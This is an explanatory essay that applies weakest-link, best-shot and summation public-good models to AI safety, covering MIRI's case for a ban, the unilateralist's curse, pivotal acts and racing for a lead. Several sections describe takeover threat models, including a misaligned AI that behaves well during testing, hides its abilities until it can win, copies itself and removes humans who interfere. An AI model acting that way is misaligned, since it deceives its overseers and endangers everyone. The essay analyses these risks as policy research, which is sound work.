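# Weakest-link global public goods and the problem of containing dangerous AI

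## Three ways in which separate efforts add up to shared protection

A weakest-link public good is a shared benefit whose level depends on whichever member of the group contributes least. The standard example is a sea wall around an island, where water comes in over the lowest stretch however high the rest is. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983. Researchers have since applied it to disease eradication, computer security, the guarding of nuclear materials and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

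Several developers are building increasingly powerful AI systems. If one of them is careless, its system slips out of control, and the damage spreads across the world, the care that the others took with their own systems may have protected nobody, themselves included. In that case, safety from catastrophic AI is a weakest-link good, because it depends on the least careful developer. Alternatively, one careful developer with a strong enough lead might be able to protect everyone, or the risks from different developers might add up, so that each one's care removes some of the danger. These possibilities differ in how separate efforts combine, which economists have a small set of tools for analyzing.

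### Public goods and free riding

Economists call a good "public" if it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from enjoying it once it exists. A lighthouse is both, since its beam guides every passing ship, including ships whose owners paid nothing towards it. Many shared things have only one of these properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives ocean fish stocks and satellite networks as examples. Fleets can't easily keep each other off the high seas, but a fish that one fleet lands is gone for the rest. A satellite network can take on another user at no loss to the others, but its operator can lock out anyone who doesn't pay.

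Non-excludability leads to free riding. A shipowner who will get the light anyway has a reason to let others pay for it. If enough shipowners reason this way, no one builds the lighthouse, even though each would have been glad to pay a share to have it.

A global public good is a benefit that no country can be excluded from and that one country's enjoyment does not use up, such as a stable climate. Within a country, the government can overcome free riding through taxes and regulations, but there is no world government to do the same among countries. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that countries have to supply these goods voluntarily. Their arrangements must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that members find it in their own interest to keep to them. AI companies have a similar incentive to free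 ride. A company that spends money on safety pays the full cost while everyone shares the benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues warn that markets may supply too little safety.

### Anarchia and the three rules

Hirshleifer set his story on Anarchia, a low-lying island where nobody can order anyone else to build. Each islander owns a piece of the coast and decides alone how high a dike to put along it. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a retelling on an economics blog, gives the island four owners called Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn. If Carl builds low, the sea comes in over Carl's land and floods Andy's as well, however high Andy's own dike is.

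The standard theory had defined the level of a public good as the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer, as Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, recount, extended it to two other cases. Each case has its own aggregation rule, meaning the rule by which separate contributions combine into the amount that everyone gets. Write g₁, g₂, …, gₙ for the contributions of n parties and G for the resulting level of the good:

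- **Summation good:** G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. The level is the sum of all contributions.
- **Weakest-link good:** G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ). The level is the smallest single contribution.
- **Best-shot good:** G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ). The level is the largest single contribution.

The same community can face all three. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe a medieval city at war. In a siege where each family guards one stretch of wall, the city's safety depends only on its laziest and most cowardly family. If champions settle the war by single combat, the outcome depends only on the city's best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

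Some numbers make the difference plain. Suppose A and B each contribute 9 units and C contributes 2.

| Rule | Level now | A gives one more unit | C gives one more unit | C gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Maximum | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

(B's extra unit has the same effect as A's. The levels in different rows measure different kinds of protection, so 20 is not "ten times safer" than 2. What matters is how each row responds to a change.)

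Under the summation rule, it makes no difference who gives the extra unit. Under the weakest-link rule, seven of A's nine units and seven of B's add no protection, and A can help only by getting C to contribute more, perhaps by paying for it. Under the best-shot rule, either B or C could contribute nothing without lowering the level, though B is useful as insurance because its nine units would keep the level at 9 if A dropped to 8.

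The last column matters most for the argument about AI. When C drops out, the group loses a tenth of a summation good, all of a weakest-link good and none of a best-shot good. We can't tell how bad it is for one AI developer to abandon all precautions without knowing which rule applies.

Anarchia is a less clear example of a weakest-link good than it looks. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out that an islander could build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland side. Suppose two owners each hold half of a square island. Protecting one owner's coast takes two side-lengths of dike, and enclosing that owner's land takes three. An owner who builds the third length stays dry whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour can then rely on the inner dike and build only two lengths, so together they build five, when a joint coastal dike would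 need only four. Separate protection is therefore possible, though wasteful, and the two owners can have different levels of it.

This is a serious objection to the example and a useful test for other examples. A good follows the weakest-link rule only where members can't protect themselves from each other's failures at a price they are willing to pay. The blog's author noticed something similar at a stream near home. When one landowner leaves debris in the channel, the blockage floods that owner's land and spares the neighbours downstream. Whether a flood reaches everybody depends on the terrain, and we need separate evidence to tell whether an AI failure would.

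### Who does the work when protection is a matter of chance

In most real systems, effort only makes failure less likely, unlike in the story, where a dike of a given height either holds or doesn't. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reworked the three rules for such systems. Varian had in mind computer systems, whose reliability depends on teams of programmers and administrators.

In Varian's model each party i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The efforts combine into a single figure F, which is their sum, their minimum or their maximum. The chance that the system works, P(F), rises with F, but by less and less. Party i's expected payoff is then

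P(F) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ.

If protection depends on the sum of the efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything and the others free ride, even if its ratio is only slightly higher than theirs. The same happens under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, free riding doesn't work, because a party that does less also lowers its own protection. Doing more than the others adds no protection either, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level, or the parties settle even lower if they expect little of one another.

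Varian then asks what happens as more parties join. Suppose everyone values a working system at 1, and let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). A party whose effort costs c per unit then wants effort to continue until the chance of failure has fallen to c. Take three parties with costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If efforts add up, the party with the lowest cost makes all the effort, and the system fails 10% of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the highest cost sets the level of effort, and the system fails at least 40% of the time. If a fourth party joins with a cost of 0.7, the summation system's failure rate stays at 10%, while the weakest-link system's minimum failure rate rises to 70%. If the fourth party's cost were 0.05 instead, the summation system's failure rate would fall to 5% and the weakest-link system's minimum would stay at 40%.

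Varian's general result is that, when parties' costs differ, adding parties makes a system more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest link. But if every party has the same costs and values, Varian finds that a weakest-link system is as reliable with fifty parties as with two. When parties differ, a larger group makes such a system less reliable because it is more likely to include a party that has unusually high costs of taking care or gains little from it.

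Anderson and Moore advise software companies to hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers. A single careless programmer can introduce a security hole, so the soundness of a program may follow the weakest-link rule. Testing may follow the summation rule, since the flaws each tester finds add to the total.

The rule also affects how the law should assign liability. For a summation system, Varian shows that it is enough to fine whichever party can reduce the risk most cheaply an amount equal to the losses a failure causes the others. That doesn't work in general for a weakest-link system, where a court has to set a standard of due care for everybody and hold liable those who fall below it. A party that met the standard owes nothing, even if the system failed.

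### Between the extremes

Few real cases fit the minimum or the maximum exactly. Arce and Sandler make this point about problems that cross borders, and they prefer two milder categories. With a *weaker-link* good, the smallest contribution affects the outcome most, the next smallest somewhat less, and so on. Pest control is one of their examples, since a farmer who sprays more than the neighbours still gains from the extra spraying, though by less and less. With a *better-shot* good, the largest contribution affects the outcome most, followed by the next largest. Their example is the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, since the second-best vaccine was still worth having.

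They give an example with two players, in which one initially contributes a single unit and the other contributes nothing. In their weaker-link case, this gives each player a benefit of 2. The benefit rises to 4 if the idle player also contributes a unit, but only to 3 if the active player contributes a second unit instead. In their better-shot case, the benefit starts at 4 and rises to 6 if the idle player contributes a unit, or to 7 if the active player contributes a second.

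Hirshleifer had a formula for the weaker-link range. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a short correction to the original article, Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If every weight is 1, the rule is the sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that decrease along the ranking give the rules between these two. In the earlier example, with contributions of 2, 9 and 9, weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give a level of 8.75. Another unit from C would raise the level by 1, while another unit from A would raise it by 0.25.

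Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a single formula that covers the whole span:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The βs are fixed weights, and ρ (rho) sets how strongly the result depends on the low contributions or the high ones. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. It approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as ρ grows towards infinity. With weights of one third each, contributions of 9, 9 and 2 from A, B and C give 6.7 at ρ = 1 and about 4.2 at ρ = −1. At ρ = −1, an extra unit from C raises the result roughly nineteen times as much as an extra unit from A, which still helps a little.

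The two formulas differ when someone contributes nothing. In Hirshleifer's version, the others' efforts still add to the level of protection, provided their weights are above zero. In Cornes and Hartley's version, if ρ is negative, a single zero contribution brings the whole level to zero. So even if AI safety is a weaker-link good, what a developer with no precautions would do to everyone else's protection depends on which kind of weaker-link good it is.

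### Barrett's classes of global public good

Hirshleifer's islanders all live in one place. Barrett carried the scheme over to countries in the book *Why cooperate?*, which sorts global public goods by what their supply requires. The research project AI Impacts (2016) reproduced Barrett's summary of the classes, which in shortened form looks like this:

| Class | Supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
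|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Defence against asteroids | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
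| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, once enough countries take part |

"Single best effort" is another name for the best-shot rule, and "aggregate effort" is another name for the summation rule. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, contrasts aggregate effort with the weakest link. Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that the world could limit climate change without them, but it could not eradicate polio if any country, however small, failed to do its part.

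Mutual restraint is a public good that exists when all parties refrain from an action. It needs its own class because parties contribute by doing nothing. Restraint costs no money, so Barrett lists no need for cost sharing, but a country that would gain from the forbidden act remains tempted to commit it.

### Applying the rules to AI

AI Impacts reproduced the classification to try it on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The 2016 essay assumes that governments lead the development, though it notes that technology companies were leading at the time. It treats the work of giving such a system acceptable goals and keeping it under control as a single best effort, like asteroid defence, since one country could solve the technical problem for all. Stopping any government from seizing the benefits for itself calls for mutual restraint.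 The essay classifies no part of the problem as weakest-link, but it warns that a race between countries could lead them to neglect safety, which would undermine the best-effort part as well.

The phrase "global public good" reached a wider audience in September 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held its third session in Venice. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The participants issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). It argues that because the risks, including loss of human control and malicious use, are global, it is "necessary to recognize AI safety as a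 global public good".

Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the three recommendations in full. States should set up an international body to ensure that each state adopts minimum precautions, such as registering models and agreeing on tripwires. Developers of the most capable systems should have to show their own governments that those systems will not cross agreed red lines, for instance by copying themselves without human direction. Independent funds should pay for safety and verification research, which should eventually grow to a third of AI research and development.

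The recommendations depend on different aggregation rules, although the scientists did not specify any. A minimum standard that every state must meet makes most sense if the worst state can undo the work of the rest. A research fund makes sense even if many states ignore it, because once somebody finds a good method, it is available to everyone.

Blomquist and colleagues made the matching explicit:

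- **Aggregate effort:** developing standards for assessing safety. They compare this with the regulation of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which needed both the producing and the consuming countries.
- **Weakest link:** basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. Their reason is that unsafe development in any location could create risks for all, much as a disease can arise in one place and cross borders.
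- **Best shot:** technical breakthroughs, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or ways of making systems more robust. Here they would concentrate resources on a few key problems and then spread the solutions globally.

The entry for standards fits its heading loosely. Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation partly to prevent "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Under a true summation rule, when a country is missing, the others lose only its share. If developers can move there, the other countries lose more, and the good starts to look like a weaker-link one. The weakest-link entry depends on the word "could". The comparison with disease shows how one jurisdiction's failure might spread to all, but not how likely that is.

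They ask policymakers to combine the approaches according to technical realities and political feasibility. They also see a danger in the label, because if safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading developers and the states that host them may find it easier to escape their own. The approaches also depend on one another. A breakthrough in verification protects people only where developers use it, so if an unsafe system anywhere can hurt everyone, even the best discovery may protect people only as far as the least willing developer uses it.

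## The view that one lax developer is enough for catastrophe

Blomquist and colleagues claimed only that unsafe AI development in one country could endanger the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an unsafe superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, and MIRI's shorter essay *The Problem* makes much the same case.

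The argument starts from misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Applied to a lax developer, one that takes markedly less care than the others from choice, haste or lack of means, it goes like this:

1. A misaligned superintelligence could harm everyone, wherever its developer was based.
2. Once it existed, nobody could stop it.
3. One developer's care does not restrain another developer.
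4. So people are safe only if every developer complies with the necessary precautions.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need malice to harm people, because almost any aim would give it a use for the energy and materials that people live on and a reason to remove anyone who might interfere. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

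MIRI argues that nobody could stop such a system. It suggests picturing, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, getting through about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that the need for experiments would slow them down, but it expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could win outright.

A cautious project can halt when it sees signs of danger, but MIRI points out that incautious projects can carry on. Aaron Scher, presenting a draft treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that the treaty has to cover the whole world because a superintelligence developed anywhere threatens people everywhere. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, takes the same position for the campaign group ControlAI.

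### Why a careful developer would fail too

The four steps are missing a reason to expect that a lax developer's superintelligence would be misaligned. Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI offer one that applies to every developer, including careful ones.

This view rests partly on how developers make modern AI. Engineers set up a learning algorithm that adjusts a vast number of parameters until the system's outputs score well, rather than specifying its aims directly. MIRI describes AIs made this way as "grown", not designed. Training selects for behaviour, and many different internal aims can produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste served this purpose until people invented junk food.

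Testing doesn't solve the problem, according to MIRI, because developers can only test safely on systems too weak to take over. Watching how someone uses power in a board game is similarly poor evidence of whether they would abuse great power in real life. A system with the wrong aims could behave well until it had a real opportunity to take over, so the first informative test would also be one where failure would be catastrophic for humanity. MIRI also doesn't expect a well-funded crash programme to help, because too few people can tell a working solution from a fatal one.

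MIRI describes superintelligence as "a sort of global suicide bomb", equally deadly in the hands of a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. If this is right, extra care does not make anyone safer, and safety depends only on whether any developer builds superintelligence. If a developer that refrains counts as 1 and one that builds counts as 0, the level of protection is the minimum of these numbers. In Barrett's classification, this is mutual restraint.

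One could also hold a milder view, that careful developers can build superintelligence safely but lax ones can't. Protection would then depend on the least careful developer who builds it. A strict safety standard for everyone would be enough under this view but useless under MIRI's.

MIRI's version implies that the danger comes mainly from somebody misjudging the odds of catastrophe. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government that understood the risks would want to build dangerous AI. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. They think people who expect cheating imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they grant that some state might take that gamble.

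### The most optimistic developer decides

The more people there are judging a risk, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

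In their model, N actors consider a project whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V. Each actor makes an estimate, which is V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, an actor correctly holds back with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

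Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. With two actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 29%, with four 50%, and with ten 82%. All of them want the best for the world and their estimates are right on average, but the actor with the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

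So the developer that causes a catastrophe needn't consider itself lax. It may have thought hard about the risks and merely be the most optimistic of those able to build powerful AI. This also helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why a research ban?*, want to stop even research into more efficient algorithms. If powerful AI could ever be trained on ordinary consumer hardware, many more people could build it.

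Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI. One is that the project has the same value whoever undertakes it, which fits MIRI's view but not the milder version, where it matters a great deal who builds. The other is that errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance that at least one of ten developers builds would be the same 16% as for a single developer. Self-interest, by contrast, makes building more likely, because a smaller error is enough to persuade a company that expects to profit.

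Actors who know about the curse can correct for it by each asking what the project is probably worth given that everybody else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before an actor goes ahead, assuming that V is equally likely to be positive or negative and usually lies within about 1 of zero. This threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. If four actors all use a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody undertakes the project worth −1 drops from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

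If one of the four actors ignores the advice, the chance of the harmful project is 21%. Most of that risk comes from the one actor, but the other three still more than halve the total risk by following the advice. So even under the unilateralist's curse, restraint by some actors is worthwhile when others don't join in.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that actors share information, follow existing laws or take a majority vote. They recognize that following national law only moves the problem from individual actors to countries, because the most optimistic country will have the most permissive law. Their model also works in reverse, for joint undertakings that any one party can spoil. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way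 if the country least in favor of it stayed out.

The historical record covers only mistakes that humanity survived, so it is poor evidence about an action that nobody could undo, even though it seems to count against worrying about one lax developer. It is good evidence about leaks and scientific heresies. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and they mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to them, builds its case on that concession.

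### Black balls and easy nukes

The actors in that model mean well, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect even hostile governments to want to live. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) also allows for people who don't. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom attributes the lack of a black one so far to luck.

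In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard can't persuade colleagues to keep the discovery secret without revealing it to them. Governments could close physics departments, but somebody abroad would make the same discovery. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Before long, extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would be destroying cities. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance.

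The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing even crimes that nearly everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake.
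- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. His threshold for devastation is well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

A dangerous technology is strictly a weakest-link problem only if a single use of it can reach everyone. Easy nukes would not meet this condition, because one bomb destroys one city. It would take hundreds of bombers to devastate civilisation, and catching half of them would save many cities. Bostrom contrasts this with a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. Catching half of the would-be attackers might then achieve very little, and Bostrom argues that the world could not tolerate even one state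 that failed to police its citizens.

### Which premise carries the conclusion

The same holds for AI. If a misaligned superintelligence could harm everyone and nobody could stop it, one failure is enough for catastrophe. But it follows that every developer has to cooperate only if one developer's care does not restrain another. If the leading developer could prevent all others from building a superintelligence, their laxness could not lead to a fatal failure, and safety would depend on the leader. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out because they think no developer could control the system that was supposed to give it the lead.

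The premise about restraint is plausible if "care" means what a developer does with its own systems, but false if "care" also includes everything that others can do to a lax developer. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want the major powers to warn that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and to use military force if the warning fails. If that worked, a government could disagree with the ban and still comply. Their conclusion is therefore that nobody may build superintelligence, which is less demanding than requiring everybody to consent to the ban. Past treaties offer some evidence on whether such pressure works.

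Critics have focused on the other premises. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis is unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question affects whether anyone could stop a rogue system, because people with years of experience controlling slightly weaker AIs might have tools for detecting and containing the first dangerous one.

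Solving alignment would not necessarily defeat the argument. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not anyone controls it. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons of mass destruction, could do terrible damage with a perfectly obedient system. Aguirre (2025) likewise thinks in *Keep the Future Human* that many of the risks would remain even if alignment were solved. A lax developer would then be one that let the wrong people use its system.

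Suppose the premises are only probably true: a developer who builds a superintelligence has an 80% chance of getting a misaligned one, such a system has an 80% chance of being able to reach everyone, and there is then an 80% chance that nobody can stop it. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance of global catastrophe from one builder. If each figure were 37%, the result would be 5%. The next table extends this to ten developers, assuming each builder's chance is independent of the others'.

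| Chance of catastrophe from each builder | All ten build | Five build | One builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |
| 5% | 40% | 23% | 5% |

If each of ten developers is certain to kill everyone unless it stops, restraint by nine achieves nothing without the tenth. If the chance is 50% for each developer, the first five to stop achieve almost nothing and the next four achieve a great deal. At 5%, every developer that stops removes a worthwhile part of the danger, and containment behaves much more like a summation good. A 5% chance that one company kills everyone would still be a strong reason to stop that company. But partial agreements would no longer be pointless, and American oversight "mirrored by a few close allies", which MIRI dismisses as insufficient, would leave people less exposed than before.

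Lower odds of disaster would also make developers harder to restrain. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted everyone to wait but feared that Hitler would not. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead with the test despite the risk.

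## The view that one careful leader can protect everyone

Some people who build AI or advise governments on it reason much like Bostrom's imagined Manhattan Project scientists, and conclude that a careful developer should try to stay ahead of careless ones. If one leader could protect everyone, safety from catastrophic AI would be a best-shot good, whose level depends on the largest single contribution.

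A leader might protect everyone in two ways. It could discover how to make powerful AI safe and publish the method. Or it could build powerful AI first and use it to stop careless developers or defend everyone against them.

### A discovery that everyone can use

Blomquist and colleagues classed technical breakthroughs in safety as best-shot goods. A team doesn't need the most powerful AI to make such a breakthrough. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI developer Anthropic, points out that a company could drop out of the race and put more of its resources into safety research for others to use.

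In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a related idea, the "Race to the Top", as part of the reason for founding the company. Other companies could adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques, and its responsible practices would attract good staff, which would push competitors to match those practices. Anthropic could then reduce the risk from the whole industry's models as well as its own.

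The idea looks even more promising if AI can do the research. A former team at OpenAI planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align stronger systems (make them pursue the aims their developers intend). In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety.

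Other developers still have to adopt the method, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that most safeguards against catastrophic AI work only if several or all of the relevant developers use them, which brings the weakest link back. Let q be the share of the danger that the best known method removes, and let aᵢ be how fully developer i applies it, from 0 to 1. If one failure can reach everyone, the level of protection is roughly

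G = q × min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

Suppose the best method removes 90% of the danger and three developers apply it at levels of 1, 1 and 0.2. Then G is 0.18. A method that removes 99% would raise G only to about 0.2. Raising the third developer's level to 0.5 with the original method would increase G to 0.45.

A method that made AI both safer and more useful would probably spread on its own. Methods that use up computing power or delay a release are harder to spread, but Amodei argues that competition for staff can outweigh these drawbacks. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own influence, and it covers only developers who compete for the same people. Such competition would have little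 effect on a secret government project. Amodei doesn't rely on example alone, and also wants laws that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory for every leading developer.

Publishing can hurt the leader too. Carlsmith notes that safety research can reveal valuable technical secrets, which gives a developer that fears its rivals a reason to publish less. Even a perfect alignment method would leave the dangers that Nielsen and Aguirre pointed to. It would prevent only a takeover by misaligned AI, one of the five kinds of AI catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list.

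### A leader that shields or polices the rest

A leader with far stronger AI might be able to protect people even from developers who ignored its methods. A "pivotal act" is a single action, carried out with AI, that drastically improves the prospects for AI safety, such as disabling the chips that every other project needs. MIRI outlined such a strategy in 2017. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes in a 2025 essay, would have accepted a powerful AI that could perform such a task even if it had just under a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain death. By 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares had concluded that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability, which leaves no trustworthy AI to carry out the act.

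Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for national leadership in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The free world must prevail* starts with military power, using the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Superintelligence could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

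Aschenbrenner expects China to be a serious competitor because it can build power stations faster than the United States and could steal American algorithms. A safety treaty seems "fanciful" to him because governments that understood the dangers of superintelligence would also see how much they could gain by breaking the treaty first.

This leaves a "healthy lead" for the democracies as the main hope. They could use part of it to work on safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. They could also enforce safety rules on everyone else. Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, where the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint and backed the arrangement with military force. In *The Project*, a later chapter, the US government takes charge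 of the effort and also uses superintelligence to defend against any new threats.

The technical forecasts in the series have held up better than the political ones, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review on a personal blog. The coalition of democracies mostly did not form, and the United States loosened its controls on chip exports.

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But a lead protects other people only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and there is little sign that the government plans to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of a White House meeting with AI executives as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China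 on AI safety* (2026) reports that, in the same week, President Trump turned down cooperation with China and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large technology companies. The White House had, however, taken steps that September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) defends a milder version of leadership, in which a coalition of democracies would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and defend its members against hostile AI. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them would. Amodei rejects rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but insists that authoritarian states must not be the first to develop powerful AI.

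Amodei also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against badly built AI. Carlsmith suggests that AI could, for example, make software much harder to hack, watch for rogue systems and speed up the development of vaccines. Many such improvements by many people might achieve as much as one dramatic action, and Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

### How much time a lead buys

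A leader can protect everyone in this way only if it solves alignment before a careless rival catches up, if its AI can then block attacks or stop the rival, and if other countries let it.

Carlsmith's 2025 model of AI safety helps with the question of time. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, which is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its range. Safety research extends the range, and risk evaluation estimates where the frontier and the range lie. Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back when the next step would take the frontier outside the range. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt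 the slime, a flashlight to see it and the patience to wait until it has gone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this model to argue against racing. A developer that cannot stop gains little from learning that its next system will be dangerous, so racing makes much of safety research less useful. Racing also leaves less time for this research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they will have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

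As a hypothetical example, suppose that AI at level 30 would endanger everyone if it were misaligned. The leader's AI is at level 10, and its safety range reaches level 14. A rival that ignores safety is at level 6. Each developer advances 4 levels a year, or 8 if it races, and the leader's safety range grows by 2 levels a year.

| Time until … | Neither races | Only the leader races | Both race |
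|---|---|---|---|
| the leader can build level 30 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| the rival can build level 30 | 6 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| the leader can build level 30 safely | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |

The rival reaches level 30 too early in all three cases. Racing puts the leader further ahead but doesn't make its AI safe any sooner. If the rival responds by racing too, the shortfall grows from two years to five.

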